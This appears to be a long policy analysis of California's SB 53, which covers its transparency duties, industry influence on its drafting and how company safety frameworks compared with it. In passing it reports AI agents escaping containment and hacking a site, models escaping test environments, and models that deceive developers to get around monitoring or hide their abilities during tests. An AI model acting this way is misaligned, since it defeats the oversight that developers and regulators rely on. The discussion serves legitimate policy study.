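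The group took no position on any particular bill. It called its approach "trust but verify" and argued for it largely from the history of other industries. Tobacco companies confirmed in their own research that smoking was harmful while telling the public the science was unsettled. ExxonMobil's researchers projected global warming with 63% to 83% accuracy while the company publicly called such projections uncertain. In both cases, the firms knew the most about the danger and had a reason to play it down, so governments acted late.

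Bommasani and colleagues concluded that a state should use what developers know about their models and require them to publish it, which is the "trust" half of the slogan. But the tobacco companies had also shown that firms can distort public understanding even when good evidence is available, so outsiders must be able to check what developers publish. To make this possible, the group recommended whistleblower protections, third-party assessments, and a legal safe harbour for independent researchers, because companies' terms of service often forbid them to test models for dangers. It also wanted a system for reporting harmful incidents.

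SB 1047 would have required developers to take reasonable care. The working group shifted the discussion to what they should disclose, and none of the eight principles in its report would require the state to judge whether a developer's precautions are good enough. The group's members expected disclosure to improve conduct indirectly, because a company with visibly worse precautions than its competitors would attract scrutiny and lawsuits.

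The group relied heavily on the companies' own safety work as evidence. To show that the danger had grown since the veto, it cited documents that developers publish with new models. OpenAI had rated its risk as "Medium" for weapons, cyberattacks and model autonomy. Anthropic had warned in February that its next model might well need the ASL-3 safeguards, which it activated in May. Google had reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro passed an early-warning threshold for help with cyberattacks. The state was therefore judging the danger by ratings and thresholds from the developers' own frameworks.

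The same material helped to show that disclosure would take companies little extra work, since they already produced much of the information for internal use. It also showed that voluntary disclosure was patchy. In a 2024 index of 14 major developers, the average transparency score was 47% on risks and 31% on the measures taken against them. Bommasani and colleagues thought industry frameworks might lead to agreed danger thresholds if independent auditors helped to make them consistent. But they wrote that "only time will bear out" whether the companies' declarations would lead to real accountability.

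More than 60 individuals and organisations commented on the draft, and at least a quarter of the submissions came from industry. The final report summarises the comments without naming who made them, so it does not show which companies asked for what. Some commenters objected to the comparison with tobacco and oil, arguing that AI companies already publish safety reports and frameworks. In the final text, the group says it did not mean to suggest that AI companies share the motives of tobacco and oil firms. Other commenters wanted more disclosures to go to the government in confidence, or doubted that the young field of third-party evaluation was ready for a larger role.

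In its own published comment, Anthropic welcomed the emphasis on transparency and said that many of the recommendations "already reflect industry best practices". It also pointed out that no law required a developer to have a safety policy, even one entirely of its own choosing, and that some developers had none. The comment did not mention liability.

### SB 53 between July and September 2025

Wiener turned SB 53 into a transparency bill on 8 July 2025, three weeks after the working group's final report. In his announcement, *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*, he credited the group and said the new duties codified voluntary commitments by companies including Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic.

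A day before the amendments, Anthropic had published its own proposal for a federal, state or international law. *The need for transparency in Frontier AI* (2025) called for large developers to publish a "Secure Development Framework", release a summary of their tests with each new model, and face legal consequences if they lied about following the framework. It would exempt smaller developers, perhaps those with annual revenue below about $100 million. The company argued that a law would stop developers from withdrawing their disclosures as models became more powerful. The proposal included no liability for catastrophes and no other incentive to make a framework effective, although Anthropic had told Newsom a year earlier that such incentives were essential.

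Wiener's July text covered much the same topics but required more. Developers had to describe their testing "in specific detail" and explain how far outsiders could reproduce their assessments. If they released a model that posed a catastrophic risk, they had to publish their reasons. At a hearing on 16 July, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) strengthened the bill again, adding annual audits and capability thresholds like those in the companies' own frameworks. It delayed the audits until 2030 so that there would be enough qualified auditors. It also limited the bill to developers with more than $100 million in revenue, to spare smaller startups.

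Amendments on 5 September narrowed the bill. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection recorded that the changes were meant "to address opposition concerns". The table compares the two versions.

| Provision | Before September | As signed |
|---|---|---|
| Independent audits | Every year from 2030 | None |
| Revenue threshold for the main duties | $100 million | $500 million |
| Maximum civil penalty | $10 million | $1 million |
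| Risk assessments of models in internal use | Published | Confidential summaries for the Office of Emergency Services |
| Whistleblower protection | Included contractors | Excludes contractors |
| Stolen model weights | Always a reportable incident | Reportable only if death or injury results |
| Power to change which developers the law covers | Attorney General | Legislature, on advice from the Department of Technology |
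| Casualties that make a risk catastrophic | More than 100 | More than 50 |

Only the last row shows a change that broadened the law. Some of the other changes matter more than they first appear to. A developer no longer has to report the theft of a frontier model's weights as a critical safety incident if nobody is hurt, even if a foreign government now has the model. Outside experts whom a developer hires to attack its safeguards lost the bill's whistleblower protection, though they may be among the first to learn that the safeguards are weak.

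The definition of catastrophic risk also became narrower for cyberattacks. The July version included a model's ability to "conduct or assist in" a cyberattack, while the final version counts an attack only if the model carries it out without meaningful human oversight. A gang that directed an attack on a power grid and used a model for help would seem to fall outside that part of the definition. Help with biological, chemical or nuclear weapons still counts, even when people direct the attack.

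The working group's advice does not explain most of these cuts. The committee's staff noted that audits fitted the group's emphasis on independent evaluation. The group had also warned against thresholds based on developer size, because a small company can build a dangerous model, and gave the Chinese AI company DeepSeek as an example. It was neutral on whether to protect contractors, saying that broader protection would improve accountability but cost more. It favoured caution about publishing specific vulnerabilities, which gives some support to keeping internal assessments confidential, but it also considered the risks from models used internally important enough to need oversight.

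The Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade associations, TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association, welcomed the September changes and asked for more. They wanted at least 60 days to correct a violation before the state could penalise it, more flexible deadlines for incident reports, and no special whistleblower rules for AI. They also wanted developers to be able to withhold trade secrets without justifying each redaction, and asked legislators to make clear that a developer was not responsible for models that unrelated companies had substantially modified. The legislature passed the bill without these changes.

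The associations also quoted the working group's warning to argue that the law should cover risky models from developers of any size. This was a fair point, and they had made a similar one against SB 1047. But extending the bill to startups would also have given it more opponents, so the request does not show that they wanted stricter regulation. Legislators had just changed the bill to cover fewer developers, raising the revenue threshold to five times the figure Anthropic had suggested.

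Anthropic was the only frontier developer on the committee's September list of supporters and opponents. Google, Meta and OpenAI were not on the list, though they may have made their views known privately or through trade associations. Anthropic told the committee that SB 53 would "formalize practices" that it and many other companies already followed, and contrasted it with the "prescriptive technical mandates" of SB 1047 the year before. Meta had considered SB 1047 almost impossible to fix, but after SB 53 was signed, a company spokesperson called the new law "a positive step", according to KQED's *Newsom Signs California AI Transparency Bill Tailored to Meet Tech Industry Tastes*.

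### Capture, absorption or learning

The law moved towards the companies between 2024 and 2025, and there are at least three ways to explain why.

One possible explanation is regulatory capture. The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries often acquire regulation and shape it for their own benefit, and several critics have described the California bills in roughly these terms. In 2024 the campaign group Consumer Watchdog reported that Anthropic's recommendations had loosened the legal liability in SB 1047. Winshell (2025), in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line*, wrote that SB 53 had become weaker after technology industry lobbying.

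The September amendments fit this account best. To satisfy opponents, legislators removed audits that their own committee had added two months earlier. The maximum penalty of $1 million per violation is also small for a company with more than $500 million in annual revenue, less than 0.2% of that revenue. But an industry in full control of the bill would probably have gotten more. The trade associations did not get the 60 days or the exemption from new whistleblower rules that they wanted, and some opposed the bill to the end.

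Another possibility is that Anthropic alone shaped the law to its own advantage. The company already had a framework, so a law that made its competitors publish one would add little to its own work, and it said openly that it wanted a level playing field. But in 2024 it had offered to accept more liability than SB 53 imposes, and its 2025 proposal suggested a lower revenue threshold, which would have covered more companies.

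The second explanation, legal endogeneity, does not depend on lobbying. Lauren Edelman, a sociologist of law at Berkeley, developed the theory from her research on American civil rights law. The Civil Rights Act of 1964 prohibited discrimination at work but left it unclear what employers had to do to comply. Employers responded with anti-discrimination policies, grievance procedures and equal opportunity offices. Personnel managers and lawyers promoted these as the proper way to comply, and judges increasingly accepted them as evidence of fair treatment, often without asking whether they worked. Edelman called the law endogenous because its meaning had come from the organisations it was supposed to regulate.

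SB 53 takes some of its content from the practices of the companies it regulates. Its central duty is to write the kind of document that the companies invented. Developers must also explain how they take account of "industry-consensus best practices", and they can meet the duty to publish a transparency report by including the information in a system card, which many of them already release with a new model. In its July 2024 letter, Anthropic came close to recommending this approach as a policy. It described protocols as public records of what companies believe a reasonable standard of care to be, and expected best practices to emerge as companies experimented.

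In California, the companies wrote their frameworks before there was a statute, and a legislator then deliberately adopted the idea, whereas in Edelman's cases a vague law came first, companies gave it a meaning, and the courts gradually adopted that meaning. Wiener described both his bills as codifying the companies' commitments, in 2024 in *Senator Wiener’s Landmark AI Bill Passes Assembly* and again in 2025. Edelman's theory explains why even the first version of SB 1047, which most of the industry came to oppose, contained a safety protocol. It explains less well why the maximum penalty is $1 million rather than $10 million.

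The third explanation is that legislators learned from people who knew more than they did. In 2024 only a handful of companies had tried to apply a safety framework to a model, and some of what they reported was useful. For example, a developer can't describe every test before a months-long training run. Anthropic also noticed that one could read the bill as forbidding outside experts from testing a model until someone had already tested it. Correcting such mistakes makes a law better for everyone. The working group, whose members did not work for the large developers, also came to favour published frameworks, although it relied on the developers for much of its evidence.

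Learning from companies and experts does little to explain what happened to the audits and the penalty. Companies have no special expertise in how large a fine should be, and the independent experts favoured outside checks. Experts' knowledge didn't settle the rules on incident reports either. New York's legislators could read the same research and company frameworks as California's, but the RAISE Act, a similar bill they passed in 2025, gave developers 72 hours to report incidents, protected contractors and set penalties of up to $10 million, or $30 million for a repeat violation.

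Each explanation therefore seems right about a different part of the law. Endogeneity best explains the decision to regulate through company frameworks, and learning best explains the more practical rules on testing. The September cuts seem to have come from bargaining with opponents, and perhaps with the governor. In the statement KQED quoted, Wiener thanked Newsom for "working with us to refine the legislation". Some of the concessions may have been meant to avoid a second veto, whether or not any company asked for them.

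### What would prove influence

Three provisions of SB 53 resemble requests made by Anthropic. Anthropic asked for 15 days to report incidents, which SB 53 allows. It asked for developers to keep a copy of their protocol for five years, and SB 53 requires them to keep unredacted information for the same period. It also wanted to exclude authorised military and intelligence operations, and SB 53 excludes risks from lawful federal activity. These similarities suggest that the companies influenced the law, but do not establish how much. Other people may have asked for the same things, and five years is a common period for keeping records.

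Anthropic published its transparency proposal one day before Wiener's July amendments, too late for legislative staff to have drafted them from the published version. Either Anthropic and Wiener had been in contact beforehand, or both were drawing on the working group's report and the earlier debate. After the signing, Jack Clark, Anthropic's head of policy, said the company was "proud to have worked with Senator Wiener", but he did not say when they had worked together or on which provisions.

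The evidence linking requests to amendments is much better for August 2024 than for September 2025. Anthropic's 2024 requests are dated, the amendments followed within a month, and Wiener said publicly that he had responded to the requests. For September 2025, the committee's summary attributes the cuts to opponents in general but does not link any particular cut to a particular request. Dated drafts with comments from the companies and the governor's office could provide that link, as could letters and meeting records from August 2025, especially if they showed that legislators planned to keep the audits until a certain company or official objected. Lobbying reports would help less, since they show who paid to influence a bill but not usually which sentences they wanted changed. Refused requests are as important as granted ones, because a company that asks for 20 changes will get some of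 them by chance.

Proof of influence would not show which explanation is right, since a company can persuade legislators with a good argument as well as with pressure. To establish capture, one would also have to show that the public would have been safer with the provisions that legislators gave up. The case for learning would be stronger if legislators had checked the companies' claims independently, for example by asking incident responders in other industries whether 72 hours is too short. If Edelman's theory applies here, California's officials and courts will tend to treat the existence of a framework as proof of safety once the law takes effect, without examining whether the framework reduces the risk.

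## What SB 53 requires and how much of it companies already did

The law Newsom signed, which LegiScan records as Chapter 138 of the Statutes of 2025, leaves almost every safety decision to the developer. It differs from some accounts still in circulation. Unlike the draft from the summer of 2025, it requires no audits and caps penalties at $1 million per violation. *California's SB 53*, an explainer the think tank Future of Privacy Forum wrote after the signing, lists contractors among the protected whistleblowers, but the statute protects only certain employees.

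### Who has to comply

*California Senate Bill 53* (2025), the full text in AGORA, sets up two tiers of developer. A frontier developer is anyone who has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 operations. Later fine-tuning and other modifications by the developer count towards the total. A large frontier developer also passes the $500 million revenue threshold, which includes its affiliates' revenue. A frontier developer with little revenue of its own therefore counts as large if its parent earns enough, as with Google DeepMind and Alphabet.

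A company that only fine-tunes someone else's model appears to fall outside both tiers, because the definition is based on the computing power that the developer itself has used or intends to use. SB 1047 would have covered such a company once its fine-tuning was large and expensive enough. SB 53 creates no register of covered developers, so each company first decides for itself whether the law applies. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, includes which companies to cover among the early choices that will shape how California manages AI risks for years.

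Most of the duties concern catastrophic risk, defined as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to over $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping the control of its developer or user. A chatbot whose bad medical advice slowly harmed thousands of people would not meet this definition.

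The definition excludes risks from information that people can find in much the same form from a source other than a foundation model (a general-purpose AI model). Anthropic's 2023 policy used almost the same baseline.

### Four verbs and ten matters

*Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, as published by Public.Law, requires a large frontier developer to "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously ..." a frontier AI framework. Implementing a framework and complying with it are separate duties. A company that promised a testing team and never hired one would have failed to implement its framework. If it hired the team but released a model before the team had finished its tests, it would have failed to comply. Companies were already writing and publishing frameworks voluntarily, so the law's main addition is the duty to comply.

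The framework must describe how the developer approaches ten matters:

1. Building national standards, international standards and the industry's agreed best practices into the framework.
2. Setting thresholds for dangerous capabilities and assessing whether a model has reached them.
3. Applying safeguards in response to those assessments.
4. Reviewing the assessments and safeguards when deciding whether to release a model or use it extensively inside the company.
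5. Using third parties to assess both the risks and the safeguards.
6. Updating the framework, and deciding when a modified model needs a new public report.
7. Protecting the weights of unreleased models against tampering and theft, including by insiders.
8. Identifying critical safety incidents and responding to them.
9. Running internal governance that makes sure staff carry out these processes.
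10. Managing catastrophic risks from the company's own use of its models, including the risk that a model gets around human oversight.

The second, third and fourth items outline an if-then commitment. The tenth extends the usual concern about customers' use of a model to the company's own use, since a company can use a powerful model for months before anyone outside has access to it.

The developer must review its framework at least once a year and update it "as appropriate". When it makes a material change, it has 30 days to publish the new version with a justification. It does not need anyone's approval for the change, and it can start following the new version before it publishes the justification.

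### A description without a standard

Each of the ten items requires the developer to describe its approach, but none specifies how good that approach must be. In the *Assembly Privacy Committee Analysis of SB 53 (September 5, 2025)* (2025), committee staff wrote that developers would have to explain "whether and how" they assess and manage catastrophic risks. If the staff were right to include "whether", a developer could satisfy the fifth item by writing that it does not use third parties.

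Under SB 1047, a court could have found the developer in the earlier example careless for spending $100 trying to break its own safeguards while its competitors spent $10,000. Under SB 53, the developer complies if its framework promises a $100 test, and probably also if it promises a test without mentioning a budget. It breaks the law if it promised to spend $10,000 and spent $100.

Companies can write exceptions into their frameworks. Stelling and colleagues found that OpenAI's and Anthropic's frameworks both had clauses allowing the company to judge its safeguards against what competitors were doing. If another developer created equally dangerous capabilities without equivalent protection, Anthropic wrote, it "might decide to lower the Required Safeguards". SB 53 does not forbid such clauses, and a company that used one would still be complying with its own framework.

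The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in 2025 prohibited developers from deploying a frontier model that posed an "unreasonable risk of critical harm", as FPF noted in comparing it with SB 53. SB 53 has no such prohibition, only a legislative finding that collective safety will depend partly on developers "taking due care". The finding imposes no duty, but SB 53 leaves existing law in place, including the law of negligence.

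The main argument for this approach is that nobody yet knows enough to write good standards. Ziosi and the other Carnegie writers argue that acting too early could lock in ineffective policies, while acting too late could leave the public exposed. They say SB 53 relies on the companies' expertise for now and provides a way to collect evidence for better laws later. Several of these writers also worked on the governor's 2025 report, so they are partly defending their own design.

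The argument holds only for a limited time, because the state eventually has to use the evidence. Newsom said the bill "does a little, not enough", according to ARI's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), a critique by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation. His office announced recommendations that the state, "not companies themselves", should set baseline standards, in the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). Moses (2026) reviewed the state's laws that same month in *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*, written for the forum LessWrong, and found none that set a substantive standard for a frontier model to meet before release.

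### What developers must report

The other duties fall partly on every frontier developer and partly on large ones alone.

| Duty | Who owes it | Timing |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a basic transparency report | Every frontier developer | At or before a model's release |
| Add summaries of risk assessments and their results | Large frontier developers | At or before a model's release |
| Send the state summaries of risk from internal use | Large frontier developers | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule the developer sets |
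| Report critical safety incidents | Every frontier developer | Within 15 days of discovery, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent |
| Make no materially false statements about catastrophic risk | Every frontier developer | Always |
| Make no materially false statements about following its framework | Large frontier developers | Always |
| Let safety staff report dangers without retaliation | Every frontier developer | Always |
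| Run an anonymous internal reporting channel | Large frontier developers | Always, with monthly updates to whoever made the report |

The basic transparency report contains little about safety. It gives the developer's website, a way to contact the company, the model's release date, its languages and types of output, its intended uses and any general restrictions on them. Large developers must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, how far outside evaluators were involved, and what else they did to follow the framework. But they only have to summarise the assessments their framework calls for, so a developer whose framework calls for few will have little to summarise.

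A developer is required to publish these reports only when it makes a model available for outsiders to use. The Office of Emergency Services must restrict access to the summaries about internal use, even among its own staff, and the public cannot get them through a records request.

SB 53 defines four kinds of critical safety incident. Three involve harm: theft of or tampering with model weights that leads to death or injury, loss of control over a model that leads to death or injury, and harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about. The fourth requires no harm. It occurs when a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

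These definitions leave out some alarming events. In 2026, OpenAI agents broke out of containment and hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. State officials said the episode did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). A loss of control that injures nobody is reportable only if it falls into one of the other categories. SB 1047 would have required reports of some near misses. The Governor of California now proposes to expand incident reporting, citing dozens of recent cases in which models escaped their testing environments.

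When lives are in imminent danger, the 24-hour report goes to the appropriate authority, which might be the police. The Office of Emergency Services can let developers follow a federal reporting rule instead of California's if the federal rule is at least substantially equivalent. Members of the public can also report incidents.

### Honesty, secrecy and penalties

The ban on false statements exempts statements that the company made in good faith and that were reasonable in the circumstances. Both conditions must hold, so an executive who sincerely but unreasonably believed that a model was harmless would not be protected.

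SB 53 lets developers redact the documents they publish to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must describe what kind of material they removed and why, as far as they can without revealing it, and keep the unredacted version for five years. SB 1047 would have let the Attorney General ask for the unredacted version. SB 53 has no such provision, so the Attorney General would need another legal way to get it, such as a lawsuit.

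The special whistleblower protection covers employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. It applies when they report to the Attorney General, a federal authority, a superior or certain colleagues, but not to a journalist. They must have reasonable cause to believe that the company has violated the law or that a catastrophic risk poses "a specific and substantial danger".

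SB 53's whistleblower protection is strong for the employees it covers. If an employee shows that whistleblowing contributed to a dismissal, for example, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the employee anyway. A court can intervene before the case ends and can make a losing company pay the employee's legal fees. Everyone else relies on an older California law that protects employees who report legal violations, including violations of SB 53. The new law does not protect an engineer outside the safety team who reports a danger that breaks no law.

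SB 53's civil penalty applies only to large frontier developers. A smaller frontier developer that publishes no transparency report breaks the law but does not owe the penalty. A large developer can owe it for failing to publish or send a required document, making a prohibited false statement, failing to report an incident, or not following its own framework. The amount depends on the severity of the violation, and only the Attorney General can sue for the penalty.

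ARI pointed out that the law has no systematic way to verify compliance, which leaves the state dependent on press reports, whistleblowers and its own suspicions. The Attorney General's Department of Justice expected to need eight staff, costing about $2 million a year, according to the Senate Rules Committee's *SB 53* (2025). That estimate included reviewing incident reports, a job the final bill gave to the Office of Emergency Services.

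### What the companies had already written

The legislature acknowledged that it was building on existing practice. One of SB 53's findings is that the major developers had already made frameworks "an industry best practice", but that not all of them reported consistently or in enough detail. A coalition led by the Secure AI Project, one of the bill's sponsors, told legislators that the requirements were "minimal compared to what companies are already voluntarily doing", according to the Senate Rules Committee. OpenAI, Meta and Google lobbied against the bill, and *Governing Frontier AI* (Tran, 2025) reported that opponents warned of duplicative reporting. Both sides had a reason to exaggerate the overlap, because supporters could use it to argue that the bill would add little burden and opponents could use it to argue that the bill was unnecessary.

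The scoring by Stelling and colleagues is a better guide to where companies stood when Newsom signed the bill in September 2025, because it covers Anthropic's framework as of May and the one xAI published in August. The researchers work at SaferAI, a group that rates AI companies' risk management. They sorted 65 criteria into four equally weighted groups and gave each company one of seven scores on each criterion, from 0% for no mention to 100% for an exemplary commitment. A firm promise scored higher than a statement that the company "may" do something. Two researchers scored the frameworks first, and two others checked the scores for consistency.

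| Group of criteria | Anthropic | OpenAI | Meta | Google DeepMind | Microsoft | Amazon | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 26% | 32% | 23% | 22% | 7% | 11% | 22% |
| Analysing risks | 21% | 28% | 27% | 21% | 13% | 16% | 21% |
| Treating risks | 41% | 38% | 20% | 27% | 28% | 23% | 5% |
| Governance | 49% | 35% | 15% | 12% | 25% | 21% | 16% |
| Overall | 34% | 33% | 21% | 20% | 18% | 18% | 16% |

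The median score for all twelve companies in the study was 18%. A company that copied the best provision on each criterion from its competitors would have scored 54%. Much of the shortfall therefore came from companies lacking provisions that a competitor had already adopted.

The researchers scored whether a company described a process, without judging whether the process was good. This approach suits SB 53, which requires much the same kind of description, though it would be a serious weakness in a study of safety. The match is imperfect because the criteria do not follow the statute's ten items. The researchers also left out system cards.

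Leaving those out affects the ranking. Meta came out slightly ahead of Google DeepMind because it made more explicit commitments on modelling threats and monitoring models after release. AI Lab Watch, which also covers what companies do outside their frameworks, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%. SB 53 makes only a company's promises enforceable, not what it does beyond them.

### Duty by duty

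SB 53's main duties are grouped below by whether they were already common practice, meaning that at least five of the seven companies had clearly committed to them.

| Duty under SB 53 | Position around September 2025 | How widespread |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a framework | All seven | Common |
| Set capability thresholds | All but xAI | Common |
| Explain how release decisions work | All but xAI, which was vague | Common |
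| Describe security for model weights | Little detail at Meta, almost none at xAI | Common |
| Link safeguards to assessment results | Clearest at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind | Some firms |
| Describe the use of third parties | Most developed at Anthropic and OpenAI | Some firms |
| Describe incident response | Anthropic, and xAI with much discretion | Some firms |
| Address models that evade oversight | Partly, at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic | Some firms |
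| Publish risk results at release | Firmest promises at Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft | Some firms |
| Offer staff an anonymous channel | Clearest at Anthropic | Some firms |
| Send California regular summaries of internal-use risk | No such channel existed | None |
| Report incidents to California by a legal deadline | No such duty existed | None |
| Pay a penalty under SB 53 for breaking the framework | No such penalty existed | None |

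Even the common practices varied in quality. Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta had tiers of thresholds that triggered different responses, and each scored 50% for them. Google DeepMind mostly used a single level for each danger and scored 25%. Many thresholds relied on phrases like "meaningful uplift", with no definition of how much help was meaningful. OpenAI's threshold for AI that improves itself was one of the few that could be measured. It would be met if progress equal to the leap between two generations of OpenAI's models took a fifth of the time it took in 2024, and that pace lasted for several months.

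xAI had gone backwards. Its draft framework contained specific capability thresholds, and Grok 4, which it released in July 2025, exceeded the draft's thresholds for cyberattacks. The final framework, published in August, left the thresholds out.

Five of the seven companies scored 75% for explaining who makes release decisions and on what basis. Security scores varied most. Amazon listed nearly three pages of measures, including particular encryption standards, and scored 74%. Microsoft scored 49%, and Anthropic and OpenAI each scored 40%. Google DeepMind tied its dangerous capability levels to security levels published by the research organisation RAND. Meta scored 10%, although it said how tightly it would restrict access at each level of risk. xAI wrote only that it had "implemented appropriate information security standards" and scored 0%.

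All seven companies listed safeguards against misuse, such as monitoring outputs or training models to refuse harmful requests. But Amazon, Microsoft, Meta and xAI did not specify which safeguards applied at which level of capability. The third item on SB 53's list concerns this link between a company's assessments and its safeguards.

Few companies made firm commitments to outside scrutiny. Anthropic promised a third-party review roughly once a year, but only of whether it had followed its procedures. OpenAI provided for outside tests of its safeguards and security. Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and xAI each scored 10% on external audit, mostly for mentioning that they might consult outsiders or could learn from them. None promised to let outside evaluators publish their findings without interference, and SB 53 does not require it.

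The biggest gap in the frameworks concerned models that might work against their own developers. The median score for safeguards against this was 6% across all twelve companies, and the highest was OpenAI's 30%. OpenAI tracked whether a model might hide its abilities during tests or undermine its safeguards. Google DeepMind set levels for a model's ability to reason about pursuing its own goals but called them exploratory. SB 53's tenth item therefore requires many companies to write about a risk they had barely addressed.

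Public reporting was less consistent than the legislature's finding suggests. Anthropic scored 77% for its commitments to share evaluation results, OpenAI and Microsoft each scored 64%, and Google DeepMind scored 43%. Google DeepMind did not promise to publish its results, but Google did report publicly that Gemini 2.5 Pro had passed an early-warning threshold. xAI promised to share results but released Grok 4 without a model card. Tran cited xAI as a company that SB 53 would force to be more open, and Anthropic as one whose existing practice the law formalised.

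Anthropic also had the clearest protections for staff. It let them report breaches of its policy anonymously and promised not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop them raising safety concerns in public. OpenAI had faced a backlash in May 2024 for pressing departing employees to sign agreements not to criticise it.

The requirements in the last three rows of the table are new almost by definition. Some companies had promised to inform governments under certain conditions. Anthropic would notify an authority if a model needed more than its ASL-2 protections, and Google DeepMind aimed to share information if a model reached a critical capability level and posed a material risk to public safety. But each company decided whether its own condition had been met, and neither promise gave California information regularly.

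### What the comparison can show

SB 53 could have improved safety by making companies without a framework adopt one, filling gaps in existing frameworks, giving the state information it lacked, and making promises harder to drop. Comparing the law's requirements with what companies did in 2025 provides good evidence about whether it led more companies to adopt frameworks and gave the state new information. The comparison provides partial evidence about whether the law filled gaps, and almost none about whether it made promises harder to drop.

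All seven companies had a framework before Newsom signed the law, so it did not cause any of them to adopt their first one. Stelling and colleagues list six other companies, including Mistral AI and Zhipu AI, that promised a framework under the Seoul commitments and had not published one. They also note that Alibaba and DeepSeek had neither made the promise nor published a framework. SB 53 would apply to these companies only if they passed both the compute and the revenue thresholds, and several are based far from California. The law may affect future companies more, because they will not be able to grow large without a framework.

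The low scores show that there were many gaps to fill, but SB 53 may not fill them well, because a company can cover a missing item in a few sentences. It is unclear whether xAI's sentence on security would count as a description of its cybersecurity practices. Some of the worst gaps are also outside SB 53's ten requirements. None of the twelve companies scored above 10% for having a process to discover new kinds of risk, and none stated how likely a catastrophe of a given size would have to be before it became unacceptable. A company could therefore probably meet all ten requirements and still score badly.

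SB 53's clearest addition is to the information the state receives. Before 2026, California had no legal right to regular summaries of the risks from models that companies used internally, or to reports of critical incidents. How much the state learns depends on the thresholds, as the Hugging Face case showed, and on how candid the summaries are. The public will learn less, because the yearly incident figures that the Office of Emergency Services must publish from 1 January 2027 will be anonymised and aggregated.

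Company frameworks from 2025 cannot show whether the law makes promises harder to drop, because that depends on what companies would have done later without it. But Stelling and colleagues found that some companies had already made revisions that weakened commitments without a clear justification. SB 53 would still let a company remove its capability thresholds, as xAI did between its draft and final versions, as long as it described some approach to thresholds. The company would have to follow the old framework until it made the change, and publish a justification within 30 days.

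The comparison also assumes that legislation had not influenced company practice by September 2025. By then, Wiener had been proposing AI safety laws for two years, and the EU had adopted its AI Act. Anything companies had done in anticipation of such laws was already an effect of lawmaking, so comparing SB 53 with existing practice understates what legislators achieved.

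## Whether companies wrote their frameworks because they expected a law

Twelve companies had published safety frameworks by the time Newsom signed SB 53. The evidence suggests that California's bills were not the main reason for most of these frameworks, though some companies may have been preparing for a law. Over the same two years, governments asked companies for such documents, competitors published theirs, and some developers came to think their next models might be dangerous. The people who designed the first frameworks did have laws in mind, but mostly laws they hoped to influence.

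### Five explanations

One explanation is anticipatory compliance, in the narrow sense of preparing for a law. Drafting a framework can take months and implementing it takes longer, so a cautious company would start once a bill looked likely to pass. It would also follow the bill's wording to avoid redoing the work.

Pre-emption is nearly the reverse, because the company publishes a framework to persuade legislators that they don't need a law. It would want to publish before the important votes, would probably oppose the bill, and would leave itself plenty of discretion.

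A company might instead want a law, or think one inevitable, and offer its framework as a template. It would publish the framework before legislators had settled on their own wording and make sure policymakers saw it. This company also expects a law, but it is trying to shape the law rather than adapt to it.

Governments can also get companies to write frameworks by asking for them. If a minister invites companies to a summit and asks what they are doing about safety, few will want to arrive with nothing to show. If this is why companies wrote their frameworks, publication dates should cluster around summits, and the companies that were asked should have published wherever they are based.

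The last explanation is that a company may write a framework without any government pressure, because it fears what its next model can do, wants to reassure customers and staff, or does not want to look less careful than a competitor.

| Explanation | Timing | Content | After the veto | Firms the bills would not reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anticipatory compliance | Once a bill looks likely to pass | Close to the bill's wording | Work slows | Few adopt |
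| Pre-emption | Before important votes | Reassuring but flexible | Work slows until the next bill | Few adopt |
| Template for law | Before the bill's text is settled | General enough for others to copy | Work continues | Some adopt, if they care about policy |
| Government requests | Around summits | Close to what governments asked for | Work continues | Those asked adopt |
| Safety, reputation or competition | Before risky models, or after competitors publish | Fitted to the company's own models | Work continues | Some adopt |

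### The dates

| Date | Company frameworks | Governments and legislators |
|---|---|---|
| 13 September 2023 | | News of Wiener's outline bill, SB 294 |
| 19 September 2023 | Anthropic's first policy | |
| 27 October 2023 | Six companies describe their safety policies | Britain publishes its guide to such policies |
| 1–2 November 2023 | | Bletchley summit |
| 18 December 2023 | OpenAI's first framework, in beta | |
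| 7 February 2024 | | Wiener introduces SB 1047 |
| 17 May 2024 | Google DeepMind's first framework | |
| 21 May 2024 | | Seoul commitments; Senate passes SB 1047 |
| Mid-2024 | First frameworks from Magic and Naver | |
| 29 September 2024 | | Newsom vetoes SB 1047 |
| 15 October 2024 | Anthropic's version 2.0 | |
| 7 January 2025 | | Wiener introduces SB 53 |
| February–March 2025 | First frameworks from Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, Cohere, G42, NVIDIA and, in draft, xAI; Google DeepMind's version 2.0 | Paris summit, 10–11 February |
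| March–May 2025 | Anthropic's versions 2.1 and 2.2; OpenAI's version 2 | |
| July 2025 | | Wiener expands SB 53; EU publishes its Code of Practice |
| August 2025 | xAI's full framework | |
| September 2025 | Google DeepMind's version 3.0 | Newsom signs SB 53 |

Anthropic and OpenAI published their frameworks before SB 1047 existed. Google DeepMind published its framework while the bill was before the Senate, but also four days before the Seoul summit commitments. Anthropic has since said that both competitors followed its lead "within a few months". That is accurate for OpenAI, which took three months, but understates the gap for Google DeepMind, which took eight.

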